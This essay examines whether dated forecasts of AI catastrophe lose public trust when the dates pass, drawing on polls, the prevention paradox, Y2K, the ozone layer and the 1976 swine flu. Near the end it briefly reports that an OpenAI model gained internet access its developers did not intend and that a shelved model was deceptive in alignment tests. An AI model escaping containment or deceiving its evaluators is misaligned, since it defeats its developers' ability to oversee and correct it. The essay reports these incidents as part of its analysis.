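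The ten-point fall in concern and its later reversal look more like fading attention than the lost trust of a cry-wolf effect. No well-known date for an AI disaster passed in 2023 or 2024, and concern had already slipped to 43 percent when YouGov (2023) asked again in November 2023. People may have got used to chatbots or grown tired of the subject. Concern also recovered quickly, and YouGov (2025) recorded a rise from 37 to 43 percent between March and June. Trust did not recover like that in LeClerc's experiment.

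Answers to YouGov's question probably overstate how many people expect a catastrophe, because someone can be "concerned" about a terrible possibility while thinking it very unlikely. When YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction in April 2023, a quarter of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. More people were concerned about AI ending the human race than about the human race ending at all, which is inconsistent if you take the answers literally, so changes over time are more informative than the percentages themselves.

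Polls taken after Coxon's warning found widespread concern. About two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a Politico poll in which most people believed the industry's warnings, though this does not show that they were terrified. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival. YouGov's earlier figure was 45 percent, but the pollsters asked different questions, so the difference can't be attributed to Coxon.

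YouGov repeated its comparison with 2023 that September. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that concern had risen from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 percent. Later that month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious.

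The partisan gap over AI looks like an early version of the one over climate change, where party loyalty explained much more of the distrust than failed predictions did. If the gap keeps growing, the same may be true for AI if a catastrophe predicted for 2027 or 2030 doesn't happen.

### Belief without much response

Premise 4 is about what people do, and the polls look different on that point. In Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI off that list, and they made up a quarter of all respondents.

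That survey came a few months before Coxon's resignation, and the figure may have risen since. Still, people can believe a warning and hardly respond to it, even before any dated prediction has failed. This may also explain an experience Wennerberg describes. At a talk by a left-wing critic of the technology industry, he asked about activists who fear extinction, and the audience laughed. He concluded that few ordinary people take such activists very seriously. The polls suggest that many people do believe in the danger but don't let it affect their votes.

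Support for regulation is much more common, perhaps because expressing it takes little effort. In April 2026, 75 percent of Americans told YouGov they wanted more regulation of AI. In September, 86 percent told Quinnipiac they supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

A 2023 YouGov experiment suggests that some of this support doesn't depend much on who gives the warning. YouGov asked randomly chosen groups about a six-month pause, varying the wording of the question. Support was 57 percent when the question mentioned no experts, 61 percent when it mentioned the technology leaders' letter and their fears, and 60 percent when it also included the critics' reply. With about 330 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

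If naming the experts adds so little support, losing trust in them might not reduce support much. But many people had already heard about the letter on the news, and YouGov had just asked them about human extinction. The experts may also have more influence on politicians and journalists than on poll respondents.

### Whose trust, and why

Steady or rising concern doesn't show that the warners have kept their credibility, because AI also became far more capable between 2023 and 2026. If, for example, that progress alone would have raised concern about extinction from 46 to 60 percent, but distrust of the warners lowered it by 15 points, YouGov would have found the 45 percent it reported in April 2026. It would have found about the same if neither progress nor distrust had had any effect.

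It also matters who is supposed to have lost trust, because one person can lose it without damaging anyone else's credibility. Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists is one of the most often mocked in AI. Yet ten years later, when he told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god.", according to Ball. The radiologist prediction was about a skill, not a disaster, and Hinton has since won a Nobel Prize, so less famous people might not be received as well.

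The movement as a whole seems to have lost influence with the White House in 2025 and gained attention in 2026. Marcus, who thinks its record is terrible, describes it as fabulous at getting publicity and funding. But more attention doesn't necessarily mean more trust, and the movement's new support seems to come mainly from one side of politics, since the figures for conservatives are flat.

There is even less evidence on whether AI researchers who never warned of anything have lost trust. Gallup found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. This could be distrust spreading from exaggerated warnings to everyone in the industry, as Jones's list of failed technology predictions would suggest. It could just as easily mean that people believe the warnings, since many of the warnings are about reckless companies. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More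 Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Fox News polls in which the share of voters confident that the federal government can regulate AI properly fell from 39 to 36 percent between 2023 and 2026. That decline is ambiguous for the same reason.

Even if trust had clearly fallen, the cause would be uncertain. Jones suspects that companies want publicity and rules that would burden their smaller rivals. Wennerberg finds the warners too calm, and contrasts them with the Stop AI protesters, whom nobody accuses of insincerity. Other people may have tried GPT-5 and been unimpressed, or may dislike whichever party is calling for regulation. None of the polls above measures trust in the warners or the reasons for it.

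Pollsters could separate some of these causes by asking about particular people. If people distrust warnings because they suspect marketing, they should trust Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, less than Hinton, who left Google. If dated predictions are the cause, trust in Kokotajlo should fall after 2027 relative to trust in people who have named no year. Pollsters would need to start soon, because they can't measure how much people trusted these forecasters beforehand once the dates have passed.

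## When a heeded warning looks like a false alarm

People may prevent a predicted disaster by acting on the prediction. When the honest boy in the fable called for help, the villagers' noise frightened the wolf away, which saved the sheep but also removed the only evidence that he had been right. Similarly, if companies or governments slow down AI because of warnings about 2027, and no catastrophe happens that year, people could lose trust in those who gave the warnings. But a boy who had imagined the wolf could also say that the noise must have scared it off.

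### Two prevention paradoxes

In 1981, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the prevention paradox, in which a measure with large benefits for a population may offer little to each person who takes part. If 50 million people adopt a habit that lowers their yearly risk of death from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, the habit saves about 5,000 lives a year. But each person has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being saved that year, and nobody can find out who was saved. Public support for such measures may be weak as a result, according to *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* (2026).

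During the COVID-19 pandemic, people began using Rose's term in a different sense, to mean that successful precautions make the danger look as if it had never been real. This effect is also called the preparedness paradox. It involves a mistake, because someone who looks back at a quiet year and decides that the precautions were pointless has misjudged the danger. Rose's paradox doesn't, since people who skip his healthy habit may understand its benefits and just not find them worth the bother.

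### Prophecies that defeat themselves

The sociologist Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a sound bank that collapses because depositors believe a rumor that it is about to collapse and rush to withdraw their money. In a footnote he named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes people's behavior so much that it fails to come true. It is now usually called a self-defeating prophecy. A prediction about Halley's comet can't fulfill or defeat itself, because it has no effect on the comet's orbit.

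Merton noticed that when a false rumor causes a bank to collapse, the person who started it will point to the collapse as proof that he was right all along. Critics can make the opposite mistake about a self-defeating prophecy, a warning that prevents the disaster it predicts, by treating the safe outcome as proof that the warning was wrong.

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas thought it would be very unfair to mock alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", he wrote in a passage quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*. The introduction to Jonas's *The Heuristics of Fear* calls him a would-be "Cassandra in reverse", because he wanted people to believe his warnings and so make them false, whereas the Cassandra of Greek myth foretold disasters correctly and nobody believed her.

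In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, the French philosopher Dupuy (2020) quotes a further clause in which Jonas says that the alarmists' blunder may turn out to be their merit. The "may" is important, because the alarmists may also simply have blundered.

Dupuy thinks Jonas's prophet is in an awkward position because he claims to know what will actually happen, but if he wants his warning to prevent it, he has to announce something he expects not to happen. An ordinary forecaster avoids this problem by predicting what will happen if people don't change their plans. Dupuy's example is Bison Futé, a French service that predicts holiday traffic. If it forecasts terrible jams on Saturday and half the drivers leave on Friday instead, clear roads on Saturday don't show that the forecast was wrong.

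Some warners rule out this defense in advance. Dupuy criticizes the French "collapsologists", who expect industrial civilization to break down. One of them, the former environment minister Yves Cochet, wrote in 2019 that the collapse of globalized society was certain in 2030, give or take a few years, and that people could now alter its course only marginally. If the early 2030s pass without a collapse, he can't say that his warning prevented it, because he said it was certain. Dupuy also thinks such certainty makes a disaster more likely, since people who believe they can't prevent it have no reason to try.

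### How much trust a precaution can save

Bayes' rule gives an idea of how far "the warning worked" can excuse a warner. Start again from even odds that he is reliable. He gave disaster a probability of p if nobody took precautions, and people then took precautions that would remove a share e of that risk. After a quiet year, belief in his reliability should be:

(1 − p(1 − e)) / (2 − p(1 − e))

For a warner who gave a 90 percent chance of disaster, the results are:

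| Share of the risk that precautions would remove | Chance of disaster that remained, if he was right | Belief that he is reliable after a quiet year (50% before) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9% |
| Half | 45% | 35% |
| Nine tenths | 9% | 48% |
| All | 0% | 50% |

Good precautions can save nearly all of a warner's credibility after a quiet year, but even perfect ones leave belief in him at 50 percent, where it started. If the precautions were certain to work, the year would have been quiet whether or not the danger was real, so it is not evidence for or against him. A successful precaution can therefore explain why no disaster happened, but it can't show that he was right. To gain trust, he needs other evidence, such as a disaster that struck people who ignored him.

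### The millennium bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so in 2000 they might read "00" as 1900. A program calculating the age of someone born in 1935 could subtract 35 from 0 and get minus 35. Engineers could check whether a system had this fault, known as the Y2K bug, by setting its clock forward.

Companies and governments spent years repairing or replacing their systems. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the cost of preparation at about $300 billion, while The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) puts it at nearly £400 billion, about twice as much. When January 1, 2000 came, very little went wrong. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* mentions a US spy satellite that stopped working for a few days and minor trouble with Internet Explorer.

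Countries that had spent little on prevention also had few problems, which casts doubt on prevention as the explanation. The Irish Times lists Russia, China and small African nations, and The Conversation says people also cited South Korea. A *Rankin On Thursday* column that month reported that skeptics were pointing to Italy.

Some skeptics had expected this. The economist Quiggin explains in *Y2K* that they wanted most organizations to "fix on failure", repairing ordinary systems only when they broke. The consulting firm Gartner had suggested that around 30 percent of failures would happen before 2000, because computers would already be making calculations about later dates. When no serious incidents occurred in 1999, the skeptics predicted that the new year would be a non-event even for countries that had done almost nothing to prepare. This was a much better prediction than "nothing will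 happen", because repairs in America could not easily prevent failures in Russia.

The CFO gave a reasonable reply in March 2000, arguing that many failures had happened but repair work had kept them small and isolated. Developing countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke, and the article said much the same of Russia and eastern Europe. A comparison with countries that faced less danger doesn't prove much. Suppose a warner had said that each of five unprepared countries had a 50 percent chance of serious failures, and none had any. If the risks were independent, someone who had been 50 percent confident in him should now be 3 percent confident. If he had given each country only a 10 percent chance because it used few computers, that confidence should fall only to 37 percent.

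This reply works less well for Italy and South Korea, which used plenty of computers. They may have benefited from other people's repairs, since a software company that fixed its product for American customers could sell the same version in Italy. If so, they are poor examples of countries without precautions, but much of the local spending elsewhere was also unnecessary.

Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, concludes that most of the money spent on Y2K was, in retrospect, unproductive or at least misdirected. He is not a neutral judge, since he counts himself, in Crooked Timber's *An echo of Y2K* (2009), among those who had called for fixing systems only when they failed. But his conclusion could hold even if the bug was real. If the first $50 billion repaired banks and power stations, and the next $250 billion went on systems that could have waited, then the warning was right and most of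 the spending was still a waste. Most likely, the fault was real and the predicted disaster was exaggerated.

It is hard to be more definite because so few people collected the evidence. Crooked Timber calls the later evaluations embarrassingly skimpy. Three weeks before 1 January 2000, the computer scientist Anderson (1999) complained in *The Millennium Bug* that many organizations had spent heavily on the problem and refused to share what they had found. He published an examination of the systems at Cambridge University, which had more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, under the subtitle "Reasons not to Panic". If more organizations had done the same, outsiders could have judged the danger before it passed.

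### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica every spring. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut production of CFCs, and later tightened the treaty to phase them out.

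The ozone layer has since dropped out of the news. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh took the lack of coverage as a sign that ozone depletion had never been anything to worry about, which is a clear example of the prevention paradox.

Scientists can only simulate what would have happened if the world had kept using CFCs. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA published a model in which CFC production kept growing by 3 percent a year. By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17 percent of its ozone, and by 2065 about two thirds. In the real world, an ozone hole still opens over Antarctica each year, but scientists expect the ozone there to recover by about 2066.

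The simulation probably exaggerates how much the treaty itself achieved, because it assumes that nobody would otherwise have reacted. It is hard to believe that CFC production would have kept growing until 2065 while skin cancer soared, and the United States had already banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978.

The chemistry is much more secure. In 1987 researchers flew aircraft into the Antarctic ozone hole and found that ozone was lowest where a reactive form of chlorine was highest. After CFC production fell, atmospheric chlorine peaked in the 1990s and began to decline, and ozone loss leveled off. The theory had correctly predicted the effects of both raising and cutting CFC emissions, and anyone with the right instruments could measure the hole. Ozone is therefore a far better example of a prevented disaster than Y2K.

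### Swine flu in 1976

In February 1976 a young soldier died at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, from a flu virus like those found in pigs. Blood tests suggested that about 230 soldiers had caught it. Experts thought a pandemic was possible and feared the virus might resemble the one from 1918, which had killed more than half a million Americans.

By the time the warning reached senior officials, the possibility had become a prediction. In March the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote in a note to the White House budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. President Gerald Ford was more careful in public. He said nobody knew exactly how serious the threat was, but he wanted to vaccinate the whole country.

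Vaccinations began in October, and more than 40 million people had been vaccinated by December, when the government stopped the campaign after doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. In this condition, the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The pandemic never came, and researchers later estimated that the vaccine had caused about one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases in all.

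The 1976 swine flu warning was a false alarm, and vaccination was not the reason no pandemic occurred. The virus had not spread beyond Fort Dix in the eight months before the first vaccinations, and countries that never vaccinated their populations had no pandemic either.

It may still have been justified. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 2 percent chance of a pandemic that would kill 500,000 Americans, and that vaccination would save half of them. Preparing a vaccine would then save 5,000 lives on average. Even knowing about the side effects, a responsible official could have decided in March to prepare it.

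The decision to start vaccinating in October is harder to defend. By then the Southern Hemisphere had gone through a whole winter without an outbreak, so the chance of a pandemic was lower than it had been in March. In a government-commissioned review published in 1978, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticized officials for treating the making and the use of the vaccine as a single decision. Officials could have stored the doses and waited for a second outbreak. The counterargument was that flu might spread across the country faster than anyone could distribute a vaccine. That is a fair point, but officials could have given it less weight with each month that passed.

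### How to recognize a prevented disaster

These cases suggest some ways to tell a disaster that people prevented from one that was never coming.

| | Y2K | Ozone | Swine flu |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened without the precautions? | Unprepared countries had few serious problems | Only simulations can show it, and they show severe damage | Countries without mass vaccination had no pandemic |
| Was there a known causal mechanism? | Yes for individual faults, but not for a general collapse | Yes, with measurements to support it | Yes, flu spreads between people, but this strain had stopped |
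| Did anything come close? | Minor failures | A hole over Antarctica every year | One outbreak on one base |
| What did people predict beforehand? | Skeptics said unprepared countries would cope | Chemists said more CFCs would mean less ozone | Officials warned of a possible pandemic |
| Likeliest verdict | Real fault, exaggerated disaster | Prevented disaster | Justified false alarm |

The most convincing evidence that precautions prevented a disaster is a comparison group that faced the same danger and didn't benefit from anyone else's precautions. A known mechanism can partly substitute for a comparison group, but it has to explain a disaster as large as the one predicted. With the Y2K bug, nobody doubted that a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900, but it was doubtful that such errors would cause society to break down.

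Dupuy writes that the world came very close to nuclear war dozens of times during the Cold War. Robert McNamara, a former American defense secretary, concluded that deterrence didn't work and that "we lucked out". Dupuy suspects that the repeated scares may have helped prevent war by keeping people from becoming complacent. The near misses are good evidence that the danger was real, but it is hard to infer from them what averted war, since they fit both views.

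People can also mistake a frightening coincidence for a near miss. Dupuy recalls his shock that his daughter had taken the Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris the day before a plane on that route disappeared into the sea. But her plane may have been in no more danger than on any other day. A near miss is informative when part of the causal chain leading to disaster has happened, as when chlorine began to destroy ozone over Antarctica.

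The safest way to claim credit for a precaution is to say beforehand what would happen without it. An explanation offered only after the predicted date has passed deserves much less weight, because by then the warner has a strong motive to invent one.

### A quiet 2027 after a slowdown

Lifland and colleagues made their November 2026 forecast conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. In the same post they call for such a slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so they hope the forecast's condition will not be met.

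OpenAI has already taken some precautions. In August 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them had gained limited access to the internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

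These steps would be a poor excuse if the November forecast failed. The two pauses lasted less than a month in total, at a single company, and both ended before Lifland and colleagues published, so they could take the pauses into account when choosing their dates. Only a later slowdown, or one much larger than they could have expected, would excuse a miss. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, which could help excuse a miss if the company shows how much delay they have caused.

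What a year without catastrophe would reveal depends on how far AI got and on who slowed down.

| What companies do in 2027 | If AI can't yet replace researchers | If it can, and there is no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All carry on at full speed | The capability forecast was wrong, or at least too early | Some evidence that the danger is smaller than warners thought, or slower |
| One company pauses for a month | Much the same, with a month's allowance | Much the same, unless that company had the most dangerous systems |
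| All the leading companies stop for most of the year | The capability forecast remains untested | Little evidence either way, because the pause may have prevented one |

AI differs most from Y2K in the middle row. A bank that repaired its computers protected mainly itself, so people could compare it with one that hadn't. An AI catastrophe on the scale that warners fear would affect careful and careless companies alike, and one careless company might be enough to cause it. If OpenAI holds back and its rivals don't, OpenAI's caution alone can't explain why the rivals' models do no harm.

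Warnings about smaller dangers can be checked by comparison. Suppose another company released a model that was as deceptive in tests as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved. If the model caused no serious trouble over a year of heavy use, that would suggest OpenAI had been overcautious. If it caused accidents, that would be good evidence that shelving Astra had prevented some. Without such a comparison, a year without accidents supports neither conclusion. Even the comparison would not settle whether AI could cause human extinction, a risk for which nobody has a theory as well tested as the chemistry of ozone.

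A model gaining internet access its developers didn't intend is closer to a near miss. It shows that containment can fail, which is one step in the chain of events people warn about, but not that the model would have done anything terrible if OpenAI had kept training it.

Forecasters also have to show that their warnings helped prompt the precautions. OpenAI's September pause followed an incident with its own model. Years of public warnings may have made the company quicker to react, but so might its lawyers or the fear of a scandal. Someone who predicted disaster in 2027 can't claim that every safety measure in the industry was a response to that prediction.

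If a forecaster takes a disaster as proof that he was right and a quiet year as proof that people listened, nothing could refute his theory. By Bayes' rule, if a disaster would raise belief in him, a quiet year has to lower it, at least a little, unless the precautions made a disaster impossible. His critics can make the same mistake by treating every quiet year as proof that the precautions were useless, since by that reasoning the Montreal Protocol would have been useless too.

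He can protect himself from the temptation by saying now how much a slowdown would delay his predicted date. He might write that a six-month pause at all the leading companies would make his median date about six months later. If that pause happens and there is still no sign of the event two years after his original date, the pause accounts for six months of the delay, and he has to explain the other eighteen months.

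## Ways to warn without a single deadline

A forecaster has to name a date before he can say how far a pause should push it back. Warners who follow the advice to stop naming years give up this ability and several other advantages. Whether the advice is good depends on how much those advantages matter and whether another kind of warning could keep them.

### What a year is good for

One argument for naming a year is that people should say what they believe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made this argument in the comments on the LessWrong post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025). He thinks anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years should say it loudly, so that others can treat the problem as urgent and the forecaster can "stand corrected when it doesn't happen".

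A date also gives opponents something definite to reject. Scott Alexander hoped *AI 2027* would be concrete enough to provoke readers into writing their own predictions, and Lunt responded with *My AI Predictions for 2027*. Lunt predicted that by the end of 2027 most people would accept that language models had reached a plateau, and that AI would produce important scientific breakthroughs only by accident. Neither prediction was doing well by December 2026, after AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem and METR had reported faster progress at Anthropic. But Lunt also predicted that nothing particularly scary would happen, and that could still prove right.

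Putting years on forecasts also helps show which forecasters expected too little. One of the LessWrong commenters compared two forecasts of the cost of training the largest AI models. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, Ajeya Cotra predicted training runs costing $1 billion in 2025. In 2022, superforecasters predicted that the largest run would cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050. Without the years, both would just be forecasts that training will become more expensive.

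Naming a year can do harm even if the prediction is right. Another commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a private talk in 2018 whose speakers took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared publicity would convince people that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. Marcus thinks investors reacted this way. A third commenter thinks that discussing timelines wastes time and polarizes people, and that most technical researchers only need to know that advanced AI "could be soon".

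### The dispute over a title

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of human extinction, disliked the title *AI 2027* from the start. In the same LessWrong discussion, he wrote that it was "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". He thought *AI 2027* was making a short-term gain at the expense of people who had been more cooperative. He had not complained at the time, because he didn't expect a complaint to have any effect.

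Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. Kokotajlo remembered arguing for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but when he checked a survey the team had used to choose the name, he found it had been his third choice, after "What 2027 Looks Like" and "Crunchtime 2027". Even its proposed web address included 2027. In hindsight, he thought only the third choice would have been better than *AI 2027*.

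Others in the discussion defended the title. One thought the alternatives would have attracted less attention, and that the project probably did more good than harm even if its dates were too early. Another pointed out that very little of the text describes what superintelligence looks like, so Kokotajlo's third choice would have misdescribed it. A commenter who thought the timelines were too aggressive still wasn't worried about the title. He wrote that nobody would hold the year against the team if AI had plainly become something extraordinary by the end of 2027, and that calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped if it hadn't.

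Within a few weeks, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, almost a million people had visited the scenario's website and 166,000 had watched one of the interviews. We can't tell how much of this was due to the title, because nobody tried a different one on a similar audience. The scenario also had a detailed story and an author who had left OpenAI, and either could have drawn people in.

The team did explain what it meant by the year. The first footnote on the front page said that the scenario showed "something like our mode" and that the authors' medians were somewhat later, though it didn't give the years. Even careful readers could get this wrong. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* said that Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 because of events since publication, and he had to explain that he had moved it before publication. Lunt had noticed the authors' statements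 of uncertainty but thought none of them changed the fact that the authors were "predicting doomsday in ~2027".

If AI does automate its own research in 2027, many people will conclude that "AI 2027" was a good title, but that would be outcome bias. Kokotajlo and Lifland both had medians later than 2027 when they published, so they thought the year in their title would probably be too early. It was reasonable to set a story in the year they thought most likely, but many people will only ever read the title, which left out their doubt about the date. "What Superintelligence Looks Like", with the dates kept to the text, would have been a fairer summary of what they believed, even if fewer people had clicked on it.

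### Whether near dates alarm people

The most relevant experiment gives little support to the assumption, made by both sides of that dispute, that a near date gets a stronger reaction. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the experiment, in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group received no date.

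Only the people who read about 2060 were significantly more worried about losing jobs than those who received no date. The researchers suggest that the distant year may have seemed more believable. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) adds that the three dated messages together raised concern about unemployment, but not support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. If people doubted that AI would take their jobs within two years, they would probably also doubt that it would kill them within four, although they might react differently to a date for their own deaths.

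One of Menon and Zhang's dates, 2026, is about to pass. If the survey company can still reach the people who read that forecast, researchers could ask whether they remember it and how far they would trust the next one. This would be a rare chance to study a real interval of almost three years instead of an imagined one.

Climate research is more favorable to deadlines. University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action* reports an experiment by Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse with more than 1,000 people. Some read a news article that gave a deadline for action on climate change, others read an article that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, and a control group read nothing. Compared with the control group, people who had read about the deadline saw climate change as a greater threat, more strongly supported making it a government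 priority, and felt more able to do something about it. The last result counts against Asayama and colleagues' fear that deadlines lead to despair.

The article that refuted the deadline also made people feel more capable, but only the deadline article raised support for political action. Since the control group read no article, some of that increase could have come from simply reading about climate change. The experiment measured reactions while the deadline was still years away, so it can't show what people would think after the deadline passed.

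In *Does 'When' really feel more certain than 'If'?*, Sleeth-Keppler, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2019) showed some of their 513 participants climate projections for about 2035 and others projections for about 2065 to 2072. The nearer dates made people neither more certain nor more concerned. But the near projections were also milder, because less warming will have happened by 2035, and this could have offset any effect of the nearer dates.

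The wording of a date may matter more than how far away it is. King's Business School's *Is that the time?* (2026) describes research in which Ozlem Tetik and David Faro compared phrases such as "water shortages by 2046" and "water shortages within 20 years". The second phrase made the threat feel closer, as if time were counting down. London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change* reports that a headline giving the time left had a 25 percent higher engagement rate, and that this kind of wording also increased donations to protect an endangered species.

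A relative deadline would be a risky way to warn about AI. Someone who says "within four years" in 2027 means by 2031, but if people are still sharing the remark in 2029, new readers will think he means 2033. He would get the benefit of a countdown but lose the fixed date that lets people check his prediction. He can have both by writing "within four years, by 2031".

*When a bleak future comes closer* (2024) found that when the time frame was short, fearful climate messages made people feel more involved than hopeful ones did. These experiments suggest that naming a year can help create urgency, but not reliably, and that choosing a nearer year can make the warning less believable. The better reason to name a year is that it lets people check whether the forecaster was right.

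### One warning in six forms

Suppose a woman has been saying that "AI will destroy us by 2030", but at the start of 2027 she believes there is a 20 percent chance of this by the end of 2030. She could phrase her warning in at least six other ways. The headlines in the table are guesses at how a newspaper would shorten each one.

| Form | The warning rewritten | What would count against it | Probable headline |
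|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by a date | "There is a 20 percent chance that AI will kill most people by the end of 2030." | A quiet 2030, but only slightly | "AI could wipe us out by 2030" |
| Full distribution | "I give it 20 percent by the end of 2030, 20 percent from 2031 to 2045, and 60 percent later or never." | A quiet 2030 slightly, and a quiet 2045 rather more | "AI doomsday could come as early as 2030" |
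| Yearly hazard rate | "For the next ten years, there is about a 5 percent chance each year that AI will kill most people, if it hasn't already." | Each quiet year, a little | "5% chance AI kills us all this year" |
| Conditional warning | "If AI can do all of an AI company's research and nobody can reliably tell when it is lying, there is a 40 percent chance that it will kill most people within three years." | Both conditions hold, and three years pass safely | "AI that does research could kill us all" |
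| Timing left open | "If anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, it will probably kill everyone. I don't know when." | Somebody builds it and people survive | "AI will kill everyone" |
| Preparation under uncertainty | "Nobody can rule out a catastrophe by 2030, and safeguards take years to build, so we should start now." | Good evidence that the chance is tiny, or that safeguards can wait | "Experts can't rule out AI disaster by 2030" |

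Three of the six headlines still contain 2030, because an editor who wants a year will use any year in the text. Someone who wants to keep 2030 out of the headlines has to leave it out of the text, which the last three forms allow.

Stating the probability of an event by a given date has the most experimental support, though much of that support comes from cases where the forecaster called an event unlikely and it happened. In the first post of her newsletter, Toner recalls an 8,500-word article from 2016 that argued for a greater than 10 percent chance of advanced AI by 2036. The claim was bold at the time, but "greater than 10 percent" is a little too safe because it covers both 11 percent and 90 percent. If advanced AI arrives in 2029, the article will have been right, but less impressively than if it had said 60 percent.

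Yudkowsky thinks statements like this did real damage. He imagines a steamship that has hit an iceberg. Somebody is shouting for the passengers to get into the lifeboats, and a few are starting to listen. Then a man in an expensive suit stands up and says that, according to his expert analysis, there is a 10 percent chance the ship will take on enough water to sink as early as next week. If it does, he says, there is a 25 percent chance of harms that deserve attention, such as passengers having to swim.

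In Yudkowsky's parable the ship is sinking, so the man's main mistake is that his numbers are far too low. If the ship had only scraped the ice, he might have been the most useful person on board. But Yudkowsky is right that a low number from a respectable source can calm people who ought to be worried. The man's two figures multiply to a 2.5 percent chance of harm. Most passengers would hear that and go back to dinner, even though drowning is far worse than a spell in a lifeboat. The man should have added, "so get in the boats". But listeners might then judge him by the advice and forget the number, as people did with Collins and Mandel's financial adviser.

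If a warning has no room for a number, "a small chance" is better than "unlikely". In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, researchers showed people a graph of projected sea-level rise and asked which amount was "unlikely". Most chose an amount outside the range of the projections. People did so less often when the phrase was "a small probability". Someone who calls catastrophe by 2030 "unlikely" may therefore give the impression that the evidence rules it out.

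A full distribution is the most informative form of warning and the hardest to repeat. In August 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland gave ranges for the arrival of an Automated Coder that began at similar dates but ended 40 years apart. That is too much for a headline, and reporters tend to pick the early end, as they did when 2030 became the climate deadline. A wide range is also hard to prove wrong, and Lifland's would still stand if no Automated Coder appeared for four decades. Lunt objects that a distribution can look more scientific than it is. He compares it to someone who admits to being highly uncertain about when he will die but estimates a particular Thursday in 2073, at three seconds past 4:18 pm.

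Shlegeris came close to stating a yearly hazard rate when he gave "maybe 20%" for a single year. A yearly rate doesn't need a deadline for the disaster, but the forecaster has to say when the rate stops applying or why it would change. A 5 percent chance every year adds up to about 40 percent over ten years and 92 percent over 50, so someone who would never say "we are almost certainly doomed" can end up implying it. People also misread rates. A "hundred-year flood" has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, but after one happens, many people assume they are safe for the next 99. Repeating the same figure every year is also likely to cause warning fatigue.

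A conditional warning is useful because it shows people what would make them safer. In the example, they could hold back AI that does research or find a way to detect its lies. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that both conditions will be met soon enough, and a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if they are, gets the same 20 percent overall. But listeners can now see which of the two estimates they disagree with.

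It is hard to tell whether the conditions hold. Even METR, with its inside access, could say only that Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold, so the public is unlikely to be able to tell. A company may also keep its best models private, so that outsiders don't learn that the warning applies until long afterwards. And an audience that hears about a condition will ask when it will be met, and answering means giving a date again.

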